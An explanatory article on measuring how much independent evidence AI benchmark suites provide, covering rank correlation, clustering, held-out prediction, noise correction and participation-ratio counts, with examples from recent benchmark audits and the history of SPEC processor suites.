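# Measuring the effective diversity of AI evaluation suites

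## What does it mean for a suite to be less diverse than it looks?

AI developers and outside safety evaluators usually report results on many tests at once. The effective diversity of such a suite is the amount of independent evidence it provides, which can be much less than the number of tests suggests. If two tests rank every system in the same order, a buyer or regulator learns little more from both than from either one.

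*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ran eight language models on 6,627 tasks from 54 tests of AI agents, which are systems that plan, use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. Each model ran with two scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and memory and turns its output into actions, for 16 systems in total. Systems that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and this shared pattern accounted for most of the variation in scores. Twelve of the tests were enough to approximate the systems' rankings on the other 42.

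An item is one question, prompt or task that receives its own score. A benchmark is a named collection of items with a scoring rule, and a suite is a set of benchmarks reported together. The nominal size of a suite is the number of items, categories or benchmarks it lists, so the Harbor suite has a nominal size of 54 benchmarks or 6,627 items. A score matrix is a table of scores with models along one side and items or benchmarks along the other. Redundancy is the extent to which a test's results can be predicted from the other tests in the suite.

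### How two tests can agree

The score matrix below covers five invented models on four invented tests, with scores out of 100.

| Model | Algebra | Physics | Translation | Refusing harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 75 | 60 |
| B | 80 | 35 | 85 | 80 |
| C | 70 | 30 | 60 | 65 |
| D | 60 | 25 | 70 | 50 |
| E | 50 | 20 | 55 | 75 |
| *Pearson correlation with algebra* | 1 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0 |
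| *Spearman correlation with algebra* | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores on two tests follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1 and depends on the size of the gaps between models. Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to ranks, where the best model gets a 1, the next a 2, and so on. It equals 1 whenever two tests put the models in the same order, whatever the gaps between them. Algebra and physics rank the five models identically, so their Spearman correlation is 1. Their Pearson correlation is a little lower because model A leads model B by 10 points in algebra but by 25 in physics.

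Physics is also much the harder test, with an average of 34 against 70, but a difference in difficulty alone does not change the overlap. Real suites also mix easy and hard tests. *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) covers 12 benchmarks of the spatial and visual skills that robots need, with average scores from 30 to 82 points. It compares pairs of benchmarks by rank because their difficulty varies so much. Ranks are also more reliable when the strong models all score near the top of an easy test.

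The duplicate column in the invented table changes which model ranks first. Averaged over all four tests, model A leads model B by 71 points to 70. Without physics, B leads by 82 to 75.

Correlations below 1 need more careful interpretation. In the Harbor study, Shi and colleagues counted a benchmark as well approximated if its Spearman correlation with one of the 12 chosen benchmarks was at least 0.7. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two tests have in common, so tests correlated at 0.7 share about half. The rest of the variation in a benchmark near that cut-off could be largely distinct information or largely noise, and 16 systems built on eight models from three companies are a small sample for telling which.

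### Precision, breadth and coverage

A long list of tests may reassure a reader that a suite has precision, breadth and coverage. More items make the score more precise by reducing the influence of luck. Breadth means that the tests measure different abilities, and coverage means that the suite represents the situations people will meet when they use the system. A suite can have any of these without the others.

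Precision is the easiest to calculate. If a model has a true pass rate of *p* and takes *n* independent items, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the error due to chance) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Quadrupling the number of items halves the standard error, so at a pass rate of 50%, 100 items give a standard error of 5 percentage points and 400 give 2.5. When items tend to succeed or fail together, the score is less precise than this formula implies. The effective sample size is the number of independent items that would give the same precision, and in this case it is smaller than *n*.

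How precise a score needs to be depends on how it will be used. *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared random subsets of items with the full benchmark, drawing 100 subsets at each size, for 18 benchmarks that test models on both images and text. For most of the benchmarks, half the items gave a ranking of models that correlated above 0.95 with the full ranking. Predicting the models' actual scores to a similar standard took over 90% of the items. The same items can therefore be redundant for someone who only wants to know which model is better but necessary for someone who has to check a score against a fixed safety threshold.

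MindCube, one of the benchmarks in Navasardyan and Davtyan's study, has 21,154 items that all test one ability, forming a picture of a scene from a few separate views. If the items were independent, a typical score would have a standard error of about a third of a percentage point, but it would still not directly measure other abilities, such as planning.

Harbor-Index, a small suite that Shi and colleagues assembled from their larger collection, is close to the opposite. They picked its 82 tasks from 29 benchmarks for difficulty, variety and sound construction. The strongest system passed 28% of them. If the tasks are independent and each is attempted once, the standard error at that pass rate is about 5 percentage points, so a gap of 3 or 4 points between two agents would be weak evidence that one is better.

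A suite can also have coverage without breadth. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard tests whether a model can correctly invoke pieces of software, and it lists 20 categories. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) used the scores of 109 models on all 20 to group categories that ranked the models alike, and found seven groups. Simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript fell into the same group, with correlations of up to 0.84. Treating those three categories as three separate skills is therefore overcounting, although a company whose programmers write Java still has good reason to want Java items in the suite, because they represent its own use.

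A large number of benchmarks doesn't guarantee coverage either. Navasardyan and Davtyan cite a survey of more than 45 spatial-reasoning benchmarks. Most of the questions in these benchmarks concern fixed relations between objects, such as which is to the left of which, and other kinds of spatial problem get little attention. Even a broad suite can leave out the kinds of questions its users ask. The four tests in the invented table span several abilities but contain nothing like the questions that nurses might put to a hospital's chatbot.

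Whether overlap is a fault depends on what the suite is for. Overlap is desirable in a test of one skill. If the items in an algebra test ranked models in unrelated orders, the test would be measuring noise, or several things besides algebra. Sha and Zhao make this point about MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Its effective dimensionality, their measure of the number of independent directions in the scores, is 1.3, which they regard as good design. Zhang and colleagues accept deliberate overlap between benchmarks in one field, since a mathematics benchmark that avoided the core skills would not represent mathematics. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report on tools for examining the internal features of language models, adds that redundancy can reduce the variance of a score and help cover a domain.

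Low diversity is a problem when the makers of a suite present it as comprehensive, or average its parts as if each provided independent evidence. It is not a flaw in a test meant to be focused. The second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, averaged six benchmarks. Two of them were BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in 14 subjects. Across 4,576 models, Sha and Zhao found a Spearman correlation of 0.96 between scores on these two, and by their measure the six scores together amounted to roughly two separate scores.

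### Why tests overlap

Some overlap comes from the way people write items. Filling in a template many times takes less work than thinking of a new problem each time, and it produces an item family, which is a set of items made from the same template, passage, code repository or intent. Results on items in a family tend to be correlated. A family can form without anyone copying text. SWE-bench asks agents to repair real bugs in open-source software, and as Sha and Zhao observe, its tasks share a routine of reading the bug report, finding the code, editing it and running the tests. They found that the average strength of correlation between two SWE-bench tasks was 0.27, about double the 0.13 in BigCodeBench, where the programming problems differ more in their logic. Both numbers look low because a single pass or fail is a noisy result, so the difference between them is more informative than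 their size.

Researchers also build new datasets out of old ones. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, has a corrected version, MMLU-Redux, and a harder version, MMLU-Pro. All three are among the six general benchmarks that *Qwen-Scope* lists for its analysis. Each revision is useful, since old questions contain errors and become too easy for strong models, but a report that includes all three does not provide three times as much evidence about general knowledge. Derived benchmarks appear even in studies of redundancy. Nine of the 22 entries in Sha and Zhao's survey are versions of either SWE-bench or BigCodeBench.

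A single ability may also go by several names. For robots, pointing means giving the location in an image that answers a request, such as the position of a named object or of a free spot on a table. Navasardyan and Davtyan found that Google's report on one model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, included four pointing benchmarks. Their own matrix of 51 models contained two, one described as "spatial referring" and the other as a test of "affordance pointing" and free space, and the Spearman correlation between them was 0.86. Another pair had less similar descriptions, with EmbSpatial meant to test spatial relations from the viewer's position and CV-Bench meant to test classical vision tasks such as judging depth and counting, yet their rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.88. Researchers who release a benchmark assume that it fills a gap left by earlier ones, but according to Navasardyan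 and Davtyan, nobody in their field had checked whether this was true.

The remaining cause is that a model's skills tend to improve together. Training a larger model on more and better data usually improves its algebra, translation and coding, so tests of quite different skills rank models similarly. Navasardyan and Davtyan estimated each model's general ability from nine benchmarks unrelated to robotics, then removed its influence from the 12 spatial ones. The average correlation among the 12 fell from 0.49 to 0.25, so general ability accounted for about half of it. Zhang and colleagues found that the different parts of a benchmark agreed more closely among the 50 weakest models than among the 50 strongest. They attribute this to weak models gaining in every skill at once as their basic abilities improve.

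This last cause, that today's developers all train in similar ways, can disappear. If someone trains differently, for instance by working hard on coding and neglecting everything else, tests that agreed only for this reason could start to disagree, while tests built from one template will probably keep agreeing whatever models come next. The correlation in the score matrix may be equally high in both cases. An evaluator who drops a test because it agrees with another won't be able to detect the change if the agreement came only from similar training.

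### Earlier work in psychology and computer design

Psychologists faced the same question when testing people. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), Charles Spearman proposed that one general factor runs through all mental abilities. A factor is an unobserved quantity that accounts for the correlations among several tests. In *The Vectors of Mind* (1934), Thurstone asked how many independent factors a researcher must assume to explain the correlations in a battery of tests. With perfect measurements, the answer is the rank of the correlation matrix, which is the largest number of its columns that one can choose without any being a weighted sum of the others. Real scores contain chance errors that raise the rank to the number of tests, so researchers have to decide which small factors to ignore.

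Thurstone also warned that because all mental tests correlate positively, a researcher can always describe them so that one factor stands out, but the exact content of that factor changes from one set of tests to another. Similarly, the shared direction in a suite of AI benchmarks depends partly on which benchmarks the suite includes.

Computer engineers began studying redundancy in benchmark suites because simulating the benchmarks was slow. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) publishes suites of programs for comparing processors, and simulating one of those programs in detail on a processor that does not yet exist can take days or weeks. In 2002, *Workload Design*, by Eeckhout, Vandierendonck and De Bosschere, used statistical analysis to choose a representative set of programs and input data. The best-known study of this kind, *Analysis of Redundancy and Application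 Balance in the SPEC CPU2006 Benchmark Suite*, by Phansalkar, Joshi and John, followed in 2007.

They first measured how each program behaved on five machines, including how often it had to fetch data from slower memory and how often the processor wrongly predicted which instruction would come next. Six such characteristics on five machines made 30 numbers per program, many of them correlated. The team condensed these using principal component analysis, which replaces correlated variables with a smaller number of uncorrelated ones. They then used a clustering procedure to merge the most similar programs step by step, and kept one representative of each cluster. Six of the 12 integer programs were enough to estimate the full group's average speed on eight commercial machines with an average error of 3.8%. For the 17 floating-point programs, which do arithmetic with fractional numbers, a subset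 of eight had an average error of 7%.

Critics had complained that the suite contained three artificial-intelligence programs and none from chip design. Phansalkar and colleagues found that the chip-design programs in an older suite behaved much like two programs already in the new one, so the lack of chip-design programs mattered less than it seemed. Of the three artificial-intelligence programs, two behaved similarly and the third was quite different. The researchers cautioned, though, that a subset chosen for variety does not reproduce the mix of programs that people actually run.

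SPEC used this kind of analysis before release. Similarity between candidate programs was one of its selection criteria, according to a companion paper, *Subsetting the SPEC CPU2006 Benchmark Suite*, by Phansalkar, Joshi and John. The practice continues with the current suite. Li, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *SPEC CPU2026*, clustered its 52 benchmarks within their four groups and found that four or five from each reproduced the group's average score with 96.4% to 99.9% accuracy. This is a lenient test because errors on individual programs can cancel in an average. Processor designers can also measure what a program demands of the hardware separately from how fast it runs, whereas AI evaluators often have only the scores.

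## How can overlap between benchmarks be detected from their scores?

An evaluator who has only a score matrix can correlate the benchmarks in pairs, sort them into groups, or try to predict each one from the others. Navasardyan and Davtyan used all three methods in their August 2026 audit of physical-AI benchmarks, which test spatial and visual skills for robots. They started from a registry of 51 benchmarks and 152 models in which most model-benchmark pairs had no published score. They selected 12 benchmarks that recur in recent model reports and cover different kinds of task, then kept the 51 models with scores on at least eight of the 12. The resulting matrix had 612 cells, of which they filled 405 from published sources and 159 by running evaluations, leaving 48 empty.

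### Correlating benchmarks in pairs

When there are no ties, Spearman correlation equals 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. In the invented table above, the algebra test ranks the five models A, B, C, D, E, and the translation test ranks them B, A, D, C, E. The ranks of four models differ by one place, so Σ*d*² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.80.

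Some researchers use Kendall's tau instead, which is the share of model pairs that two tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Algebra and translation agree on eight of the ten pairs, so tau is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) found that Pearson correlations between benchmarks were about 0.2 higher than Kendall's tau for the same data, so cut-offs for "high" agreement don't carry over from one measure to another.

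In the physical-AI audit, the average Spearman correlation over all 66 pairs of benchmarks was 0.487, and 34 pairs were above 0.5. Only two pairs exceeded 0.8, and Navasardyan and Davtyan call these substitutes. EmbSpatial and CV-Bench had a correlation of 0.876 (95% CI 0.78 to 0.93), and the two pointing tests, Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench, had a correlation of 0.860 (95% CI 0.73 to 0.93). At the other extreme, model rankings on VSI-Bench, which uses questions about videos of rooms, and BLINK, which uses questions comparing several images, were unrelated (0.002).

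When the researchers removed the influence of general ability, the average absolute correlation roughly halved to 0.250, and only six pairs stayed above 0.5. The effect varied greatly between pairs.

| Pair | Original correlation | After removing general ability |
|---|---|---|
| EmbSpatial and CV-Bench | 0.876 | 0.784 |
| Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench | 0.860 | 0.801 |
| ERQA and MindCube | 0.656 | 0.613 |
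| ERQA and EmbSpatial | 0.729 | 0.197 |
| ERQA and CV-Bench | 0.725 | 0.243 |
| VSI-Bench and BLINK | 0.002 | −0.363 |

The substitutes barely changed, so they share something more specific than general ability. ERQA, a test of planning and reasoning for robots, agreed with EmbSpatial mostly because capable models do well on both. Some of the remaining 0.250 is due to chance, since even unrelated benchmarks would have an average absolute correlation of about 0.11 with 51 models.

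Correlations are higher in the collection of language-model benchmarks kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, where the median Spearman correlation is 0.73. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI gives the number of benchmarks as both 17 and 15. It also reverses the two category medians in one place, but only the order given here fits its conclusion that agreement is nearly as high across categories as within them.

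The age range of the models may explain part of this agreement. METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, has scores for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank models released so far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking could more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

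In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this unevenness by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks themselves. They labelled each benchmark with the concept it is meant to measure. Scores on benchmarks of different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as closely as scores on benchmarks of the same capability. But scores on safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. An evaluator who relied on labels would overestimate the variety of the capability benchmarks and might wrongly drop a safety benchmark as a duplicate.

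### Sorting benchmarks into groups

Hierarchical clustering groups benchmarks by their pairwise correlations. The distance between two benchmarks is one minus their correlation, so identical rankings have a distance of 0 and unrelated rankings a distance of 1. The procedure starts with each benchmark in its own group, then repeatedly merges the two closest groups and recalculates the distances until one group remains.

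In the invented table, algebra and physics merge at a distance of 0. Translation has a correlation of 0.80 with each of them and joins at 0.20. The test of refusing harmful requests has a correlation of 0 with algebra and physics and 0.10 with translation. Its average distance from the three is therefore 0.97, and it joins last. Stopping the merging at a distance of 0.5 would leave two groups among the four tests.

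Navasardyan and Davtyan used average distances in this way. The EmbSpatial pair merged at 0.12 and the pointing pair at 0.14, while BLINK stayed on its own branch. Desai and colleagues instead used the largest distance between any two members of the groups. This stricter method keeps two unrelated tests from joining a tight group merely because both resemble a third.

The diagram adds no information to the correlations, as Navasardyan and Davtyan acknowledge, and the procedure produces groups even from random numbers. Benchmarks can also group together for reasons other than a shared skill. Desai and colleagues found that in some cases benchmarks with the same scoring format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than benchmarks of the same concept. The two pointing benchmarks, Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench, are the only ones of the 12 physical-AI benchmarks that require a model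 to output coordinates, and the other ten are multiple-choice. Part of the agreement between the two pointing benchmarks could come from how well each developer trained its model to write coordinates.

Grouping can also show that a test is mislabelled. BBQ is a set of questions intended to measure social bias, but Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases, so readers may learn little about bias from them.

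### Predicting each benchmark from the others

A benchmark can add little even if no other single benchmark has closely matching scores, because a combination of the others may still predict its scores. To check for this, Navasardyan and Davtyan used ridge regression to predict one benchmark's score from a weighted sum of the other 11. Ridge regression penalises large weights, which keeps the weights stable when the predictors are correlated and there are few models. The researchers left out one model at a time, fitted the weights on the rest, and predicted the missing model's score.

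The usual measure of prediction accuracy is *R*² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors)/(sum of squared differences from the average score). It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for guessing the average every time, and negative for predictions worse than that.

The held-out *R*² ranged from 0.319 for RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, to 0.727 for Where2Place, with a median of 0.47. Pairwise correlations can miss overlap between one benchmark and several others combined. No single benchmark had a correlation above 0.8 with ERQA, so none shared more than about 64% of the variation in ERQA's scores, but the other 11 together predicted 71%.

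Testing predictions on held-out models matters a great deal when there are so few models. In a later part of the audit, the researchers predicted RoboSpatial, another robotics benchmark, from eight others using 27 models, and measured the fit on those same models. *R*² was 0.816, compared with a held-out value of 0.351 using all 11 benchmarks. The two calculations differ in method and in the models they cover, but much of the gap is probably overfitting, since eight weights and a constant can fit many quirks of 27 models.

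A low held-out *R*² is weaker evidence of uniqueness than it appears. EmbSpatial's *R*² was only 0.463 even though it has a close substitute, and RealWorldQA's was the lowest despite a correlation of 0.758 with ERQA. One reason may be that *R*² depends on the size of prediction errors, while Spearman correlation depends only on how models rank. The weakest model on EmbSpatial scored 43, nearly four standard deviations below the average of 73, and a bad prediction for one such model can sharply lower *R*².

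Benchmark scores can be predicted even when most of the model-by-benchmark matrix is empty. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with only 23.3% of the cells filled. They hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. This is accurate enough to help decide whether a test is worth running, but often too coarse to separate leading models. They also caution that a predictable benchmark may still be necessary, because running it shows where a model fails.

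Such predictions are less certain to hold for new models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores for 27 newly released models, using older models and five known scores for each new one, and the median error rose only to 4.83 points. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data* (2025) covers a related task, predicting a model's score on a full benchmark from a few of the benchmark's items. All 11 methods it examined worked best among similar models, and their accuracy fell sharply for models stronger than those used to fit the methods.

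### Overlap among abilities, items and benchmarks

The 2025 study of multimodal benchmarks by Zhang and colleagues used correlations at three levels. Many of these benchmarks divide their questions by ability, such as reading text or judging positions. The study defines an ability's redundancy as the average correlation between the model ranking for that ability and the rankings for every other ability in the benchmark. The benchmark's redundancy is the average across all its abilities.

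This average is easy to read but can hide a duplicate. If the four tests in the invented table were four abilities, algebra's redundancy would be (1 + 0.80 + 0)/3 = 0.60, even though physics produces exactly the same ranking. Finding the pair still requires the individual correlations.

MMBench is a broad test of image understanding. Among the 50 strongest models, scores for recognising the emotion in an image overlapped strongly with scores for recognising social relationships. Recognising celebrities, which depends more on knowledge, was relatively independent of the other abilities. Among the 50 weakest models, most pairs of abilities had correlations above 0.6.

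For items, Zhang and colleagues used the random subsets described earlier and counted a ranking as nearly identical to the full one if the two correlated above 0.95. This threshold is less demanding than it sounds because the subset is part of the full test. Even if every score were pure noise, scores on half the items would correlate with scores on the full test at √0.5, or about 0.71. To reach 0.95, the two halves of the test need to correlate with each other at only about 0.8. The measure therefore shows how many items a stable ranking needs, and it can be high even when no two items resemble each other.

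The study defines a benchmark's overlap with others as its average correlation with the other benchmarks in the same field. It used 37 models to compare four mathematics benchmarks that include images. MathVista had the lowest correlation with the others. Between 30% and 40% of its questions fell outside traditional mathematics, including questions about charts and general questions about pictures. When the researchers removed the general picture questions, MathVista's correlation with the other benchmarks rose considerably. The low correlation had come from off-topic material, so it would be a poor reason to value MathVista as a distinct test of mathematics.

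*Benchmark^2* (2026) treats agreement between benchmarks as a sign of quality. It averages Kendall's tau between a benchmark and others in its field, and counts a result above 0.7 as high consistency. Whether high agreement indicates quality or redundancy depends on what the benchmark is for.

### Few models, missing scores and ceilings

Correlations from a handful of models are very unstable. With five models, the minimum that Epoch AI requires for each pair of benchmarks, two unrelated rankings reach a Spearman correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Perlitz and colleagues found that with small samples, correlations had a standard deviation of nearly 0.25 from the choice of models alone. For one pair of chatbot benchmarks, Kendall's tau ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99. They recommend using at least ten models, chosen at random from the full range of ability. They also found lower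 agreement among models close together in rank, so a correlation across the full range is weak evidence of whether two tests agree on the best model.

Correlations from large samples are more reassuring. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the correlation between BBH and MMLU-Pro is 0.96. Sha and Zhao checked it in seven subgroups, including separate model families and size ranges, and it stayed between 0.883 and 0.971.

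The evidence can also be weaker than the number of models suggests, because related models tend to have similar strengths and so are not independent observations. Nine of the 51 models in the physical-AI audit are different sizes of InternVL3.5, and several others are robotics versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Desai and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole model families when they calculated confidence intervals.

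Missing scores are a separate problem because they are not missing at random. Developers choose which results to publish, and most evaluators concentrate on popular models and recent tests. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's data, a pair of benchmarks often had only 5 to 12 models in common. If the gaps are filled with each benchmark's average score, two tests released at the same time may look alike just because they lack scores for the same models.

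Published scores may come from different test conditions. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) compared two small language models on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points when the prompt contained no worked examples, but trailed it by 16.6 points when the prompt contained two. In a matrix that mixes scores from both set-ups, a difference in prompting would look like a difference between models.

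Ceilings distort correlations when many models score close to 100. An improvement from 90 to 95 halves the errors, but Pearson correlation treats it like an improvement from 50 to 55. Zeng and Papailiopoulos replaced each percentage *s* with log(*s*/(100 − *s*)), which spreads out scores near both ends of the scale. Spearman correlation avoids unequal steps by using only ranks, but neither method can recover the real order of nearly tied models. If the order of the top ten models on an easy test is due to chance, that test will correlate less with a harder test of the same ability.

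### Correcting for noise

Noise can hide overlap even without a ceiling. Each observed score is a lasting difference between models plus some error, and the reliability of a test is the share of its score variance that comes from the lasting differences. Independent errors increase the variance of both tests without making them vary together, so they push the correlation towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

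Charles Spearman's 1904 correction estimates what the correlation between two tests would be without measurement error. It divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the tests' reliabilities. Suppose two tests have an observed correlation of 0.60 and reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8. The corrected correlation is 0.60/√(0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.80, which raises the tests' shared variation from 36% to 64%. With these reliabilities, even two tests of exactly the same ability would have an observed correlation of only about 0.75, so an evaluator looking for pairs with observed correlations above 0.8 would be likely to miss them.

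Researchers can estimate reliability by repeating the evaluation with different prompts or random seeds and checking how closely the results agree, or by splitting the items into halves and correlating the two sets of scores. If the halves correlate at *r*, the reliability of the full test is 2*r*/(1 + *r*). Splitting the items captures luck in the choice of questions but misses errors that affect both halves, such as a prompt that one model misunderstands.

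A benchmark's size gives a rough idea of the noise from its choice of items. RealWorldQA has 765 items and an average score of 68%, which implies a standard error of about 1.7 points if the items are independent. Scores in the physical-AI audit had a standard deviation of 9 points, so this noise would make up only about 4% of their variance and cannot explain why the other benchmarks predicted RealWorldQA so poorly. Differences in prompts or in how evaluators extracted answers might explain it, but as Navasardyan and Davtyan note, separating noise from a distinct skill would require repeated runs that developers do not report.

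The correction is sensitive to errors in the reliabilities. In the worked example, reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 would give a corrected correlation of 0.93, while 0.8 and 0.9 would give 0.71. Li and Ni correlated two measures of how difficult training images are for a model, separately for each of 100 image classes and with only two training runs. Some estimated reliabilities were close to zero or negative, and the standard formula gave impossible correlations, above 1 or below −1, in 70 of the 100 classes. They propose correcting only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then using the upper ends of their confidence intervals in the formula, which makes the correction smaller.

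*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that the formula is exact for Pearson correlation but only approximate for rank correlation. The formula also assumes that errors on the two tests are unrelated. If the same faulty software fails to read a model's answers on both benchmarks, the shared error raises the observed correlation, and the correction then raises it further.

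## How many independent tests does a suite contain?

A suite of 12 benchmarks has 66 pairwise correlations, more than most readers will study. The participation ratio summarizes them as the number of equally important, unrelated tests that would show the same concentration of variance. Physicists devised the formula, neuroscientists use it widely, and researchers began applying it to AI benchmarks in 2026. It works well for comparing suites measured on similar data. As a literal count of abilities, it can be too high or too low, because noise raises it and one dominant ability lowers it.

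### Eigenvalues and the participation ratio

Each model is a point in space, with one coordinate for each test. We rescale each test's scores to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The points form a long, thin cloud if the tests rank models alike, and a round one if the tests are unrelated. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest. Each later component is the longest direction at right angles to all the earlier ones, and there are as many components as tests. The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix are the variances of the cloud along these directions. They add up to the number of tests because each test contributes a variance of 1.

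The Spearman correlation matrix for the four invented tests has eigenvalues of 2.74, 1.01, 0.25 and 0. The first reflects what algebra, physics and translation share. The second comes almost entirely from the test of refusing harmful requests, and the third from the difference between translation and the other two subjects, algebra and physics. The fourth is zero because algebra and physics produce the same ranking.

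The participation ratio is

(sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of the squared eigenvalues)

If *n* eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, this formula gives *n*. For the invented tests it gives 4²/(2.74² + 1.01² + 0.25² + 0²), so the four tests count as about 1.86 independent tests.

You can compute the participation ratio without finding the eigenvalues, because their squares have the same sum as the squared entries of the correlation matrix. For *k* tests, the ratio equals *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*m*), where *m* is the average squared correlation between different tests. Squaring removes the sign, so a test that ranks models in exactly the opposite order to another lowers the count as much as a duplicate would.

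When every pair of tests has the same correlation *r*, one eigenvalue is 1 + (*k* − 1)*r* and the other *k* − 1 are all 1 − *r*. Their squares add up to *k*(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*²), and dividing *k*² by this total gives

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*²)

If every pair of six benchmarks correlates at *r* = 0.8, their correlation matrix has one eigenvalue of 5 and five of 0.2, so they count as 36/25.2, or 1.43, tests. Twelve such benchmarks count as 1.49. As the number of benchmarks grows, the count approaches 1/*r*², which is 1.56 here, so no number of benchmarks at that correlation can count as two tests. The limit is 4 at a correlation of 0.5 and about 11 at 0.3.

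For a given average correlation, the ratio is highest when all pairs are equally correlated. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, a neuroscience paper, expresses the ratio in terms of the average and spread of the correlations, and a wider spread lowers it. The 12 physical-AI benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.487, so they would count as 3.3 tests if every pair were equally correlated, but the pairs varied widely. Navasardyan and Davtyan found that one component held 55.2% of the suite's variance. That limits the count to at most 3.1, which it would reach only if the other 11 components shared the rest equally.

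### Other formulas give other counts

Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank* (2007), proposed a count based on entropy, which measures how evenly a total is divided. For a correlation matrix, the method converts each eigenvalue to its share *p* of the total variance, calculates −Σ*p* ln *p*, and raises *e* to that power. Like the participation ratio, it gives *n* when *n* eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, but the two can differ a great deal in other cases.

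The table compares four formulas for tests that all correlate at 0.8.

| Formula | 6 tests | 12 tests | 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| Participation ratio | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.55 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | 2.05 | 2.50 | 4.09 |
| Count based on the variance of the eigenvalues | 2.80 | 4.96 | 36.6 |

The last formula is one of several that geneticists use to adjust for running many related significance tests at once, and *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* reviews them. In *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial for psychologists, Del Giudice (2020) advises against the last formula because it usually overestimates the count, and against the formula in the top row because it depends only on the largest eigenvalue. Del Giudice recommends the entropy-based count for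 general use and the participation ratio for a more conservative estimate.

In this example, the entropy-based count grows without limit because the small eigenvalues always hold about a fifth of the variance, and each new test divides that fifth among more directions. Whether an evaluator should count those directions depends on what they contain. If each test measures a skill of its own, the participation ratio understates the variety. If the leftover variance is only measurement error, the entropy-based count rises with every test even though the new tests measure no new skills. Neither formula can distinguish the two cases, so a report that gives an "effective number of tests" should always name the formula.

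### BenchScope's 22 benchmarks

The broadest application to AI so far is BenchScope, which Sha and Zhao released in March 2026. They start with a matrix with *T* tasks as rows and *N* models as columns, where 1 is a pass and 0 is a fail. They subtract each task's average pass rate from its entries. If 80% of models pass a task, a pass becomes 0.2 and a fail becomes −0.8. This centring removes differences in average difficulty between tasks, leaving only differences between models. They then break the matrix into its principal components and calculate the participation ratio, which they call effective dimensionality.

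The tasks are centred but not rescaled to equal variance, so tasks of medium difficulty carry the most weight. A task that half the models pass has a variance of 0.25, while one that 90% pass has a variance of 0.09.

The count also depends on the choice of centring. Subtracting each model's average pass rate as well removes differences in overall ability and raises the count from 28.9 to 62.3 for BigCodeBench and from 7.9 to 30.8 for SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of SWE-bench. The order of the benchmarks stays the same.

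In the table below, the largest component is the largest share of variance that any one direction explains, and the last column gives the count that random results would produce.

| Benchmark | Rows × models | Participation ratio | Largest component | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, instruct | 1,140 × 126 | 33.0 | 14.7% | 113.5 |
| BigCodeBench, complete | 1,140 × 153 | 28.9 | 16.5% | 134.9 |
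| BigCodeBench-hard, complete | 148 × 199 | 18.5 | 20.6% | 84.9 |
| BigCodeBench-hard, instruct | 148 × 173 | 18.3 | 20.3% | 79.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 × 134 | 7.9 | 34.4% | 105.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,257 × 47 | 6.8 | 36.4% | 46.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,055 × 52 | 6.2 | 37.0% | 49.6 |
| LiveBench | 494 × 195 | 5.9 | 33.5% | 139.8 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, 43 subtasks | 43 × 188 | 4.5 | 41.2% | 35.0 |
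| BBH | 24 × 188 | 4.4 | 41.8% | 21.3 |
| SWE-bench Test | 1,839 × 24 | 3.8 | 49.6% | 23.7 |
| SWE-bench Lite | 299 × 84 | 3.7 | 51.5% | 65.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 301 × 13 | 2.9 | 57.6% | 12.5 |
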